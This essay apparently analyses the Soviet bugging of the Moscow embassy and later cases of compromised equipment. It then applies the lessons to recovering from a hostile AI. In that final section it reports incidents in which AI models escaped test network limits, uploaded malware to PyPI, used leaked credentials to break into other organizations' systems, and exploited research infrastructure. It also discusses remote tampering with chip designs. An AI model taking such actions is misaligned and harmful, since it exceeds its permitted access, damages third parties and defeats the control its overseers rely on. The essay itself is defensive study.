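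Almost all the more specific details come from the press, mostly from anonymous officials. *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'* (Gertz, 1987), a Washington Times article, is the fullest early account. The Seattle Times added more in 1990, partly confirming a book by the journalist Ronald Kessler.

| Reported find | Reported purpose | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in columns, floor planks and bricks | Listening | Gertz |
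| About 500 metal frames for the outer brickwork, connected electronically | Linking listening devices | Gertz |
| Steel beams sensitive to sound | Picking up speech and the vibrations of code machines | Gertz |
| Bugs at welds between steel beams, as dense as the steel | Listening without showing up on ordinary X-rays | The Seattle Times |
| Reinforcing rods cut to different lengths | Apparently antennas | The Seattle Times |
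| "Batwing", a device shaped like a bow tie inside a concrete wall | Supplying power for up to 100 years | The Seattle Times |
| Gold wires between reinforcing rods | Unknown | The Seattle Times |

The reports of devices in columns and floor planks are the most credible, because the Senate committee confirmed that the Soviets had embedded devices throughout the structure and Gertz's sources said that searchers had removed several in late 1986. Explanations of how the system worked are less credible. Gertz's article wrongly says that the typewriter bugs picked up the sound of typing, and it dates the removal of the Soviet workers to August 1982, three years too early.

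As people repeated guesses, they also began to state them as fact. The rods were described in 1990 as "apparently" antennas, but in 2012 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Soviets had altered them "to serve as transmitters".

The antenna theory is physically plausible. A metal rod responds most strongly to radio waves about twice its length, so a one-meter rod in open air responds best at about 150 megahertz. Surrounding it with concrete lowers that frequency. An engineer could make parts of a wall respond to particular signals by choosing the lengths of the rods. The Seattle Times' sources believed that the KGB could aim microwaves at the building and recover sounds from changes in the reflected waves. The Great Seal bug had worked on a similar principle, but it was a single object that a technician could take off the wall. If the arrangement of the building's steel served the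 same purpose, there might be no separate device to remove.

### Diodes, wrenches and tin cans

The searchers also found loose diodes, pipes, wrenches and tin cans in the concrete. Diodes are cheap electronic parts that let current flow in one direction. They are effective decoys because nonlinear junction detectors pick up echoes from them even when they are not connected to anything. The new chancery produced too many of these echoes, a different problem from the typewriter implant, which had suppressed them.

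Suppose that builders scatter 99 loose diodes for every real bug, and that both give the same echo. Only one echo in a hundred will then come from a real bug, even if the detector never misses. Searchers have to break open the concrete to check each echo, so checking them all would mean demolishing the wall. Dan Mica, a former congressman who had investigated the embassy's security, said that removing all the junk would leave "a structure worse than Swiss cheese".

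Ordinary building parts also caused confusion. Some columns had steel cores, and many of the concrete parts contained steel plates for welding, so metal on an X-ray was not suspicious in itself. Comparing the columns with normal ones would have helped. The chancery used a building system common in Moscow, so other buildings in the city presumably had columns of much the same design, but the Americans could not realistically take those apart to examine them.

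Some of the suspicious features may have been bad workmanship. *The Art of High-Tech Snooping* lists odd cavities in the walls among the signs of bugging. The National Bureau of Standards, which was looking only for structural faults, recommended checking every joint between the concrete columns for missing filling, and found gaps around interior walls that needed closing. Builders also leave scrap in concrete, so a tin can is weak evidence of bugging, though loose diodes are much harder to explain innocently.

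In 1987, nearly two years after the search began, Schlesinger's investigation concluded that the Americans did "not yet understand either the technology or the underlying strategy". Three years later, according to The Seattle Times, officials still could not explain the gold wires or why the Soviets had made an upper floor unusually thick where the code room was planned.

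## Whether a bugged building can be made secure

In April 1987, after three closed hearings, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that the United States demolish the new chancery and plan another. Its argument had five steps:

1. The Soviets had put listening devices throughout the structure.
2. The Americans did not understand the system well enough to counter it.
3. Nobody could therefore certify that searchers had removed or disabled every device.
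4. Doubt about the building would therefore be permanent.
5. Secret work needs a building free of such doubt, so this one had to go.

The presence of bugs was the best-supported part of the argument, since searchers had already taken devices out of the structure. Witnesses told the committee it would be difficult even to say how to combat the bugging, let alone do it, and Schlesinger's investigation agreed in June. Without knowing the system's design, searchers couldn't tell when they had found all of it.

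The fourth step is a stronger claim, the committee's statement that significant doubt would "always exist". But engineers who could not explain a device in 1987 might have worked it out by 1990. A better reason to expect lasting doubt was that nobody could finish the search without wrecking the building. Hyde writes in *Embassy Moscow* (1990) that studying the devices in the lower five floors had become too slow and expensive, and that engineers worried about what earlier removals had done to the structure.

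The last step has two gaps. First, doubt about a building is a reason to keep secrets out of it, which does not require tearing down rooms where clerks issue visas. Second, if secret work required certainty, no replacement would qualify either. The committee asked only for "a reasonable assurance that it has not been compromised" for the new chancery. It argued that a building put up under American control would give better grounds for trust than any amount of searching in the old one. This comparative argument is stronger, but it makes the price relevant.

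The intelligence agencies took a similar view. The CIA's *NSPG Meeting Re* (1987), talking points for the agency's director to use with President Reagan that July, recommended dismantling and rebuilding "significant portions" of the chancery. It added that replacing the whole building would be ideal if time and money were no constraint.

### Cost, delay and diplomacy

The government had already spent about $23 million of the $65 million budgeted for the chancery. The committee replied that keeping the building would commit the country to more spending "to no foreseeable gain". That is a good answer to anyone who wanted to keep it because of the money already spent, but a structure with its walls, floors and roof in place might still have been worth something to another user. According to Hyde, officials said they had looked for one and failed, because turning the offices into apartments would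 cost far more than building new ones and possible office tenants were not interested. These officials wanted demolition, so they had little reason to search hard.

The estimated price also rose. In September 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *5 Floors of U.S. Embassy May Be Rebuilt* reported a State Department estimate of about $109 million to rebuild the whole chancery. By 1990 the estimate was $270 million. A review by Congress's auditors, GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), found that security accounted for most of the later figure, and that missed deadlines and higher inflation had probably added another $13 million. The auditors did not judge whether all the security was necessary. The 1987 and 1990 estimates may also have covered different work, so the increase can't be attributed to delay alone.

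The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 16 to 0 against the $270 million plan. Hyde asked in reply what it was worth to stop the Soviets from learning American negotiating positions in advance. The United States had an 85-year lease on the site, so the KGB could have hoped to listen for decades. Over the length of the lease, $270 million comes to about $3.2 million a year, ignoring interest. The State Department was willing to pay the full amount from its own budget. Hyde attributes this partly to rivalry with the intelligence agencies, whose money would have given them influence over embassy security.

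Demolition and rebuilding would take about five and a half years, during which the staff would stay in the old embassy. Some members of the House Appropriations Committee thought safe and decent working conditions should come first. Hyde answered that security mattered more than convenience, which was not quite fair, since he listed fire among the old building's hazards. The timetable was a better argument, because building on another site meant negotiating for land, which the State Department expected to add two or three years. Unofficial guesses later rose to five years or more, because the city of Moscow and even the local borough might now have to agree.

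Delay also harmed security, because the old embassy was hardly safe. In December 1988, twenty months after the Senate committee had asked for improvements there, its chairman complained in *Letter to George P. Shultz from David L. Boren* (Boren, 1988) that the State Department had still not decided on some of the security features or on how to transport and store the building materials securely. According to Hyde, when the renovation went over budget, the department cut the money meant for protection against spying, such as secure conference rooms.

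Rebuilding on American terms also required Soviet consent and, according to the CIA talking points, would take "unprecedented cooperation". The Americans had some leverage, because the 1972 agreement provided for both countries to occupy their new embassies at the same time, and the United States was keeping the Soviets out of their new chancery in Washington. Shipler (1987), in *Senator Says Russians Should Pay To Clear New Embassy of Bugs*, reported that Senator Patrick Leahy wanted to keep them out until they paid for the damage.

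Arthur Hartman, ambassador until 1987, was less worried than the senators. According to Hyde, he told members of Congress in 1985 that the embassy could operate securely despite bugs, and that eavesdropping even helped him by giving him more channels to the Soviet leadership. A diplomat may well want to be overheard occasionally, but he also needs a private place to decide what he wants the other side to hear.

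### The options and their prices

Schlesinger, who spent five months on the problem, proposed a compromise. According to Time's *Bugproofing The Embassy*, the United States would keep the lower five floors for routine use, rebuild the top three to be bugproof, and put the most sensitive work in a new six-story annex. He accepted that nobody understood the bugging system, but concluded only that secrets should be kept elsewhere.

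The Reagan administration rejected his plan, according to the Los Angeles Times, and began sounding out Congress on rebuilding the top five floors for $87 million. The next day, officials told members of Congress that they would wait at least a year before deciding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decision a Year Away on U.S. Moscow Embassy, Congress Told* (1987). Reagan endorsed demolition in October 1988, three months before leaving office. The Bush administration studied the matter again and reached the same conclusion in December 1989, but Congress then refused to pay.

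Hyde gives the estimates as they stood in October 1990.

| Option | Estimate | What would lie beneath the secure space |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | Five bugged floors |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | Three bugged floors |
| Tear down and rebuild | $270 million | The old foundation and basement |
| Finish the building and add a secure annex | $320 to $350 million | A new foundation |

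Replacing the whole building was estimated to cost only a third more than replacing the top three floors. The 1987 figures were similar, with five floors costing 80 percent as much as the whole building. The builders presumably needed guards, cleared workers and protected shipments however many floors they replaced. But Hyde himself called the estimates unreliable, and GAO pointed out that nobody had yet produced a building design.

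The demolition plan kept the Soviet-built foundation and basement. Some critics objected, and Sheymov's warning about tunnels to the foundations gave them a reason. The administration answered that it could keep the risk small and that the KGB might also get into a new foundation. The annex avoided the old foundation, but it was the most expensive option and needed land that the United States did not have.

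### Whether to live with the old bugs

Some people argued that it would be better to live with Soviet devices from the 1970s than to give the KGB a chance to put more advanced ones in a new building. The idea has some appeal, since people can work around a microphone if they know where it is and what it picks up. But the Americans did not know this about the chancery's bugs.

Hyde replied that a device's age doesn't matter if it works. The Americans had recently removed microphones from their Leningrad consulate that had apparently been there for decades and still worked well. He thought the greatest Soviet advances were in hiding devices, and these had depended on the Soviets casting the concrete and supplying the labor, which the Americans would not allow again. He also suspected that the KGB might let searchers find a few devices to make them think they had found them all. If so, the bugs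 found in a room would be a poor guide to what the KGB could still pick up there.

He conceded that even after elaborate precautions nobody could "swear that not a single bug was somehow slipped in", and that a building clean on its opening day might not stay so. But he claimed that a new building would not be full of devices from the start, and that better guarding would make later attempts riskier for the KGB. This is a reasonable standard because it considers how hard it would be to plant a bug, not just whether one might be present, and in the existing chancery the KGB had needed only to cast a column to plant one.

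Hyde also saw the demolition as a chance to learn. Workers could not dynamite the building, because American families lived next to it. They would have to take it apart piece by piece, at a cost of about $10 million, and could examine the pieces as they went. He expected the best-hidden devices to be in the top three floors, where the most secret work was to be done. Investigators could use what they learned there to inspect other buildings, including the embassies of allies who had also let the Soviets build for them.

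This argument is persuasive because dismantling the building would be useful even if the new one were not completely free of bugs. The typewriters offer a precedent, since inspectors found the last ten bugged typewriters only after the NSA had taken others apart. But the argument is stronger for dismantling part of the building than for dismantling all of it. If the best devices were on the upper floors, removing those floors would provide most of the lessons.

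### The KGB's confession

In December 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved, KGB head Vadim Bakatin unexpectedly gave U.S. Ambassador Robert Strauss a thick file and a case of electronic devices from his office safe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Bakatin said these were the plans of the bugging and the instruments used, and that he wanted the American government to have them with "no strings attached". He hoped the United States would now finish the building and move in. Bakatin had discussed the handover with Soviet leaders beforehand, but hard-liners accused him of treason.

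Strauss thought the gesture was sincere. He replied that if he tried to use the building, people would believe that Bakatin had given him three-fourths of the bugs and kept back the rest.

The Americans could check each entry in the file by opening the concrete at the place it described, but they could not confirm this way that the file was complete. Bakatin could have been sincere and still handed over an incomplete file. He had taken over the KGB only in August 1991, six years after the Soviet workers left the site, with orders to dismantle the organization. He had to rely on subordinates for the file, and some of them might have wanted to hide working devices from both him and the Americans.

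An obvious test would have been to compare the file with devices that searchers had already found. A device in the wall but not in the file would have proved an omission, but a full match would have been weak evidence that the file was complete. Suppose the searchers had secretly found 20 devices and the file listed all of them. If the KGB had left out a quarter of its devices at random, the chance of such a match would be 0.75^20, or about one in 315. But the KGB would have had no reason to choose at random. It would have held back the best-hidden devices, which searchers were least likely to have found, so the file could match all 20 and still be incomplete.

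Little evidence from later years has become public. In a 1999 interview published by ADST, which records American diplomats' recollections, Hartman said he did not know whether the Russians had revealed everything. He also doubted that the intelligence agencies knew, even then, exactly how the system was supposed to work. If he was right, either the file was incomplete or the agencies could not make sense of it. But Hartman had left Moscow more than four years before the handover, so he may not have heard what the agencies learned.

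In 1994, more than two years after the government received the file, Congress approved $240 million to replace the top of the building. Evidently the file had not persuaded officials that they could clear the upper floors of bugs and use them for secret work, though the decision does not show that the file was incomplete.

### New floors on an old base

The plan that Congress approved, nicknamed "Top Hat", resembled Schlesinger's without the annex. Contractors would take the eight-story building down to the sixth-floor slab and add four new floors and a penthouse. The new floors would hold the sensitive work, and the old ones would serve for public functions and other low-security activities. The Los Angeles Times says the builders removed two floors, while other accounts say three. The counts may differ because some people took the slab to be the sixth story's ceiling and others took it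 to be the floor.

The result was a trusted part on an untrusted base. The Americans controlled the new floors from design to delivery, but these stood on columns that the Soviets had cast. Such an arrangement can work because the base has to be reliable in only one respect. The lower floors had to hold up the new ones, but they did not have to be secure against eavesdropping. Engineers could test their strength, and the National Bureau of Standards had already found the structure generally good apart from repairable faults.

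However, the boundary between the old lower floors and the new upper ones had to be secure. Columns, pipes, cables and elevator shafts normally run the full height of a building, and any of them might carry sound, vibration or an electrical signal down to a device below. Removing the upper floors would have cut the channels that Sheymov had described, but the builders then had to keep anyone from extending those channels into the new floors. Equipment could also cross the boundary, so a typewriter from a lower office needed the same checks before going upstairs as one arriving from outside.

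The staff also had to discuss secrets only upstairs. Hyde thought it humanly impossible to confine every mention of secret work, or thinly veiled reference to it, to special rooms that were often uncomfortable and out of the way. Someone who would never discuss a negotiating position in the cafeteria might still remark there that the arms control team would be working all weekend. The apartments on the compound presumably also contained Soviet bugs, and nobody planned drastic measures to clear them, so the staff had to be just as careful at home.

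Even if everyone followed the rules, the KGB could still learn something useful from the lower floors. Personnel records, schedules and office quarrels are unclassified, but Hyde pointed out that they help an intelligence service choose whom to recruit. A recruited employee could then carry secrets out of even the best-built room in the embassy. This is the most serious objection to a partial rebuild, because better construction upstairs would not prevent such recruitment. It is a weaker argument for replacing the whole building, since the KGB could learn much of the same from bugged apartments and from following people in the street. Hyde acknowledged that no American embassy was secure throughout.

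Political conditions had changed by the time work began, and in June 1992 Russia agreed to let the United States finish the building to an American design, with American materials and a largely American workforce.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the contractors' workers had to hold top secret clearances and sign secrecy oaths, and that the lead firm had no public telephone number. Armed American guards escorted building materials, furniture and other equipment from Finland into Russia. New construction started in September 1997, and the embassy opened in May 2000, almost fifteen years after the Americans had locked out the Soviet workers.

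The magazine puts the cost at more than $370 million but does not break down the total, which may include money spent before 1985. It is therefore unclear whether replacing only the upper floors was cheaper than the full demolition that Congress had refused to fund.

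## When distrusting everything costs more than it saves

Replacing the top of the bugged chancery cost the United States hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending that much makes sense only if it prevents a greater loss, and such losses are hard to estimate. Nobody knows how much the KGB learned even from the bugged typewriters, which the NSA took apart and understood.

### How much harm the typewriters did

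Maneki calls the typewriter attack "a lucrative source of information for the Soviets". She has good evidence that the implants could capture most typing, but very little about the content of the documents, because the FBI had failed to trace the machines' users. One official who spoke to CBS in 1985 urged "considerable seriousness" about the possible losses, while another admitted that nobody knew for sure which secrets had been lost.

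The shipping dates limit how much the KGB could have collected. If all sixteen machines had been in constant use from the month they shipped until July 1984, the KGB would have had about 60 years' worth of one typewriter's output. About 39 of those years come from machines whose implants ran on batteries, and nobody has published how long the batteries lasted. If the Soviets also switched the implants off for a time after the Americans found the chimney antenna in 1978, the total would be even lower.

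According to Hyde, Ambassador Hartman told members of Congress in 1985 that the typewriter bugging was less serious than people believed. Hyde was attacking Hartman's record, but Stars and Stripes (1988), the American forces' newspaper, also reported that Hartman considered accounts of the embassy's security problems overblown. Hartman knew better than most what his staff wrote and how much of it would have surprised the Soviets. But he was defending his own management, and he presumably knew no more than the FBI about which pages his staff had typed on bugged machines.

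Kolbe, the former CIA officer who reviewed Haseltine's book, writes that nobody has seriously suggested that the CIA lost an agent or an operation because of the implants. He also sees no indication that the Soviets bugged the CIA's separate computers and communications equipment. He thinks human spies do more damage than bugs, and the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, supports this view. According to a 1994 U.S. congressional report, Ames carried five to seven pounds of messages out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags. On 13 June 1985 he gave the Soviets documents identifying more than ten important American sources, some of whom they later executed.

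Kolbe's argument covers only the CIA's losses, but diplomats used the typewriters too. When a negotiating position leaks, the other side concedes less, and there is no arrest to investigate. The typewriters probably did less harm than Ames, but the evidence is too limited to quantify the harm.

### The Marine guard affair

In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the American embassy in Vienna, confessed to the CIA's station chief there that he had been helping the KGB. ADST's *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014) recounts that he had begun an affair with a Soviet embassy employee while he was a guard in Moscow, and that she introduced him to a KGB officer she called her uncle. Lonetree gave the KGB floor plans of the Moscow embassy and, after his transfer to Vienna, bags of secret cables meant to be burned.

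Early in 1987 another guard, Arnold Bracy, told investigators that Lonetree had admitted letting the KGB into the Moscow embassy. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Suspected of Letting KGB Agents Into Embassy* reported that officials feared for the top three floors, which housed the coded communications center, the CIA station and the ambassador's office. One official said it appeared certain that the KGB had compromised the communications center. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence based its worst-case presumption about the embassy's equipment on this alleged break-in.

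The government acted before anyone had confirmed Bracy's story. Time's *No Entry* reports that officials closed the embassy's shielded meeting room, tore out cipher machines and other communications equipment, and sent messages to Washington by courier through Frankfurt. According to Time's *Fallout from the Scandal*, the State Department replaced five communications centers at $5 million each: one in Moscow, one in Leningrad, one in Brasilia and two in Vienna. These measures and a worldwide investigation of the Marine guards cost more than $100 million, of which the five centers made up only about a quarter.

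Distrust also made ordinary work much harder. Time's *Crawling with Bugs* (1987) describes diplomats in Eastern Europe writing sensitive messages in longhand and staff in Moscow passing notes on children's erasable slates. An assistant secretary of state traveling in southern Africa refused to report to Washington until he could do so in person. Ambassador William Brown, whom Shultz had asked to review the affair, visited Moscow and found a security officer sitting beside the Marines on duty.

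Shultz took a special communications van to Moscow in April 1987 to avoid relying on the embassy's equipment. Technicians had tested it in Washington for emissions at the frequencies they believed the Soviet bugs used, and one of them said it "radiated like a microwave". Nobody suggested that the KGB had tampered with the van. It may have leaked signals by itself, in which case using it replaced the risk of bugged equipment with the risk of leaky equipment.

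The evidence that the KGB had entered the embassy soon proved unreliable. Bracy withdrew his statement, and Stars and Stripes (1987) reported in June that the Marine Corps had dropped the espionage charges against him for lack of evidence. Prosecutors also dropped the charge that Lonetree had let Soviet agents in, although a court-martial convicted him of espionage for what he had given the KGB. After his conviction, he denied letting anyone in and passed lie-detector tests about it. By the end of August, according to the U.S. Congress report, most of the CIA team investigating the arrests of its Soviet agents thought the Lonetree case was a "dry hole" as an explanation for the arrests. In February 1988, CIA and FBI investigators concluded that Lonetree had very probably not let the Soviets in.

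The lie-detector tests add little to this conclusion, since Ames passed one in May 1986, a year after he had started spying. Bracy's retraction matters more, because his statement was the main reason to believe in the break-in. A panel led by former defense secretary Melvin Laird was more cautious, telling Reagan that what had happened might never be known, but that conditions at the embassy would have permitted the alleged incidents. This doesn't contradict the investigators' finding, because they were judging whether the KGB had got in, while the panel was judging whether it could have.

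Replacing the Moscow communications center was reasonable in March 1987. One of its former guards had admitted to spying, the alarms depended on a single Marine, and waiting for a trial might have exposed months of messages. The case for replacing the center in Brasilia seems much weaker. The publicly reported link was a guard suspected of spying, who was living there with a Russian woman he had met in Moscow. If suspicion of one person is enough reason to distrust the equipment everywhere he has served, each transfer will add another post's equipment to the list.

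The Marine affair also distracted the CIA from Ames. Its team had been trying since October 1986 to find out how the KGB had identified so many of its agents, and it spent several months on the possibility that Soviet intruders had read CIA records in the embassy. In September 1987 Ames wrote a message to the KGB speculating that Lonetree would divert attention from his own case. When the team gave up on Lonetree, it had to start over, and the hunt for a traitor did not resume until 1991. Other false leads and a reorganization also contributed to the delay. In February 1988 investigators were still concentrating on the idea that a technical attack on the embassy might explain most of the losses, perhaps because it was easier to suspect the equipment than a colleague.

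### Working computers that an agency destroyed

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a small agency in the US Commerce Department, shows what can happen when a clerical mistake leads to total distrust. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated* (2013), the initial warning was genuine. In December 2011 the Department of Homeland Security told the Commerce Department that it had detected a possible malware infection on the department's network, and the department passed the warning on to the EDA.

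A member of the department's response team then tried to find out which machines might be infected, but requested the wrong network records. According to Techdirt's *Your Tax Dollars At Work*, which quotes the inspector general, the responder gave the EDA a list of 146 components on its part of the network, and the EDA mistook it for a list of suspected infections. In January 2012 the agency had its systems disconnected from the department's network to keep the malware from spreading. Its staff lost their email and website, and its regional offices lost access to databases. Employees had to use surplus laptops from the Census Bureau.

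CIO's *Agency destroys $170K worth of IT gear over non-existent malware threat* reports that the recovery effort went ahead even after an outside contractor had found only minor, easily removed infections. Officials "remained convinced" that there could be extremely persistent malware somewhere, perhaps from a foreign government, according to HuffPost's *Commerce Dept. Wasted $2.7 Million In 'Misunderstanding' Over Hacker Threat*. The agency destroyed equipment to make sure that no infection could survive. Nextgov's *Commerce Trashes $170,000 Worth of Tech to Disinfect Imaginary Viruses* (2013) reports that only six components were infected and that the inspector general found only common malware.

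The EDA had some reason to fear an attack, since malware can be very hard to find and foreign governments do attack American agencies. Its officials defended their actions as "an abundance of caution", but they never checked the list that had alarmed them. The NSA had been more careful in 1983, when it sent its own analysts to examine the ally's implant before planning to replace anything.

The EDA spent roughly $2.7 million on its recovery, half its yearly IT budget according to CNNMoney (2013). The equipment it destroyed was worth about $170,000, or 6 percent of that total. The EDA also went about a year without its normal systems. Once the department set out to restore them using services it already had, the work took just over five weeks. The inspector general recommended that the EDA not destroy any more of the equipment it had taken out of service.

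### Email appliances that patches could not repair

In 2023, the security company Barracuda Networks had much better reasons for telling customers to throw equipment away. Its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that screens incoming mail, had a flaw in the software that scanned attachments. According to the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023), suspected Chinese hackers sent emails with specially formatted attachments, and the appliance carried out the commands hidden in them during the scan. Nobody had to open the message. The earliest known attacks were in October 2022, about seven months before the flaw was discovered.

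Barracuda first distributed patches, but on 6 June it told customers to replace impacted appliances "regardless of patch version level", as quoted by AusCERT (2023), an Australian computer security organization. A patch can fix the vulnerability an intruder used without removing malware he installed. Techzine's *Barracuda wants customers to replace vulnerable ESG devices* reports that malware had remained active on appliances after the patches. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, repeated the advice to replace them in *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023).

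In August the FBI called the patches ineffective and said it was still seeing active intrusions. It also warned that the hackers had often hidden signs of their intrusion, so scanning the appliance alone could easily miss it. A clean scan was therefore weak evidence that an appliance was safe, as a clean sweep for bugs had been at the Moscow embassy.

It was unclear how many of Barracuda's email security appliances needed replacing. The company estimated that about 5 percent of appliances in use showed signs of intrusion. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* passed on the company's advice to replace compromised devices and check that the others were up to date. An FBI notice told customers to remove all the appliances, but elsewhere it referred to all "affected" ones. If the FBI meant every appliance, customers would have had to discard about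 twenty for each one that showed signs of intrusion. Some of the other nineteen might have been clean, and others might have held malware that the hackers had hidden well.

Replacing the appliance was not enough, because the hackers had used some appliances to get into the rest of their owners' networks. The FBI told customers to change the passwords and certificates stored on the appliance and to search their network records for connections to the hackers' servers. A customer who replaced only the appliance might have left an intruder elsewhere on the network who still had a working password.

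Barracuda's instruction was proportionate for the appliances that showed signs of intrusion. The attack was real, the malware had survived the patches, and the instruction covered one product instead of everything its customers owned. The FBI's broader advice is more debatable, since whether it was proportionate depends on how many intrusions the scans had missed.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Replace equipment when the fall in the probability of compromise, multiplied by the loss that a compromise would cause, exceeds the cost of replacement and disruption:

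(p₀ − p₁) × L > C + D

Here p₀ is the chance that the present equipment is compromised, and p₁ is the chance that its replacement would be. L is the loss from continuing to use compromised equipment, C is the price of replacing it, and D is the loss from the disruption. L includes only future losses, because replacing the typewriters could not undo what the KGB had already read. p₁ is never zero, because an adversary may reach the new equipment too.

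Suppose a foreign ministry suspects that an adversary is reading the computers in one of its embassies. If so, it expects to lose $40 million over the next four years. New machines would cost $1.5 million, and the disruption would cost another $0.5 million. The ministry thinks the new machines would have a 1 percent chance of being compromised.

| Estimated chance that the present computers are compromised | Fall in the probability | Expected loss avoided | Replace for $2 million? |
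|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | $0.4 million | No |
| 6% | 5 points | $2 million | Break-even |
| 15% | 14 points | $5.6 million | Yes |
| 50% | 49 points | $19.6 million | Yes |

The decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 6 percent, and nobody can measure it that precisely. One official might say 2 percent because no one has found anything wrong, while another might say 15 percent because the same adversary has bugged an ally. Both estimates are reasonable, and neither official has a long record of similar cases to support theirs.

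An inspection may not settle whether to replace the computers, because the ministry may not know how reliably the test finds implants. If the second official's estimate of 15 percent is right, a clean result from a test that catches half of all implants lowers the probability of an implant to about 8 percent, and the ministry should still replace the computers. If the test catches 95 percent, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.9 percent, and the ministry should keep them.

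The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss were $300 million instead of $40 million, the break-even chance would fall from 6 percent to about 1.7 percent, and even the first official would have to favor replacement. The typewriter case shows how uncertain an estimate of the loss can be.

The rule also can't correct a bad estimate. EDA officials thought they had a widespread infection, so they could have set p₀ close to 100 percent and concluded that spending $2.7 million was worthwhile to prevent any larger loss. If they had expected replacement to lower the probability by only one percentage point, the loss would have had to exceed $270 million to justify the spending, which is hard to imagine for an agency of 170 people. It would have been most useful to ask where the list of 146 components came from.

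It is therefore better to start with the break-even probability than with a best guess at the true one. Often the evidence clearly puts the true probability above or below break-even. For a Barracuda appliance with known malware on it, p₀ was close to 100 percent, and no plausible adjustment would have changed the answer. When the evidence is close to the line, a cheap test may be more useful than further argument about the number. In late 1985 the CIA suspected that the KGB was reading its messages to the field, so it ran tests to see whether the KGB would react, and saw no reaction. The KGB might have recognized the bait and ignored it, but the tests were presumably much cheaper than replacing the communications system.

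Waiting for a test also costs money. In the invented example, a loss of $40 million spread evenly over four years is about $830,000 a month. At a 15 percent chance of compromise, each month's delay costs about $125,000 on average. A two-month wait for a good test would cost $250,000 and might save the ministry most of the $2 million. Acting at once would make more sense if the adversary could use the delay to do more damage, as the Soviets did while they were still building the new chancery. The ministry could also reduce the cost of waiting by keeping its most sensitive work off the suspect computers, and by storing any machines it removes instead of destroying them, so that they can be reused if the alarm proves false or examined by investigators if it proves true.

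## What the Moscow case can teach about computers compromised by a hostile AI

Suppose an AI system has been working against the organization that runs it. For some months it has had access to the organization's computers and networks, and perhaps to its hardware and software suppliers. The staff find out and have to rebuild while copies of the AI may still be running on machines they haven't checked. Like the NSA in 1983, they know that a capable adversary could have tampered with their equipment, but they don't know which items it changed.

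No one has publicly reported a case of a hostile AI compromising computers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, uses "rogue AI" for a system that operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. He considers only the most extreme case, an AI that is spreading around the world and threatening catastrophe. A single compromised company or government department is closer to the Moscow embassy, and incidents in 2026 make such a compromise easier to imagine.

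In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

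Anthropic found that the models had kept to the exercises the testers set, had worked alone and had not tried to conceal what they did. An AI that hid its changes would be a much harder opponent. This finding also comes from Anthropic itself and does not cover a separate incident that the British government's AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

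In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then exploited OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. Passwords and access tokens are easy to change, so Hugging Face could distrust many that showed no sign of misuse.

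The NSA's operation in Moscow succeeded largely because of six conditions:

1. The NSA could get equipment from a source that the KGB had probably not reached.
2. It had reference standards for untampered machines.
3. The implants were large enough to show up on an X-ray.
4. The KGB did not find out about the operation in time to stop it.
5. The equipment was in one building and weighed about ten tons.
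6. The KGB was using the typewriters to listen, so it wanted them to keep working.

Vermeer does not mention Gunman, and neither does *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on RAND exercises about an attack by rogue AI agents. The comparison with Moscow is therefore this section's own, and it is only as good as the match between the two cases on each condition.

### Equipment made before the AI had access

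The KGB could tamper with a typewriter only where its officers had physical access to it, but an AI with network access could reach a supplier remotely. The PyPI incident was a small example of this involving software.

Hardware suppliers are exposed too, because most companies that design chips send their design files to outside factories. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker could alter these files remotely, in transit or in the factory's storage. The factory would then make the altered chip by its normal process, without anyone there taking part in the attack.

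An attacker could also act earlier, while engineers are still designing the chip. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI tools can help hackers plant hidden flaws in computer chips* (2025) reports on research from New York University's engineering school, which found that widely available AI systems can insert hard-to-detect vulnerabilities into the code that defines a chip. Careful design may not remove every weakness. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 chip designers tried to secure layouts for a modern manufacturing process against three attackers, and even highly optimized layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

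Against an AI, the date of manufacture may be a better safeguard than distance. A computer built, disconnected and locked away before the AI had access to anything cannot contain the AI's changes, whoever made it. Chips also take months to manufacture, so if the AI first got into a supplier's systems in March, a machine already in use that month cannot hold a chip that the AI altered at the factory. Staff could therefore rule out this kind of tampering in much of their hardware by checking purchase dates, if they have kept the kind of records that the Moscow embassy routinely destroyed.

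Old machines are slower, and their software has well-known flaws that the AI could exploit as soon as someone connected them to a network. Someone also has to set them aside in advance. Even with the president's approval, the NSA was 200 typewriters short.

### What clean source code can hide

Software is much easier to compare with a reference standard than a typewriter is. An examiner looking at an X-ray has to decide whether an extra coil matters, but two copies of a program are either identical or not. To save time, staff can compare hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash, and with a good hashing method nobody can practically construct an altered file with the same hash.

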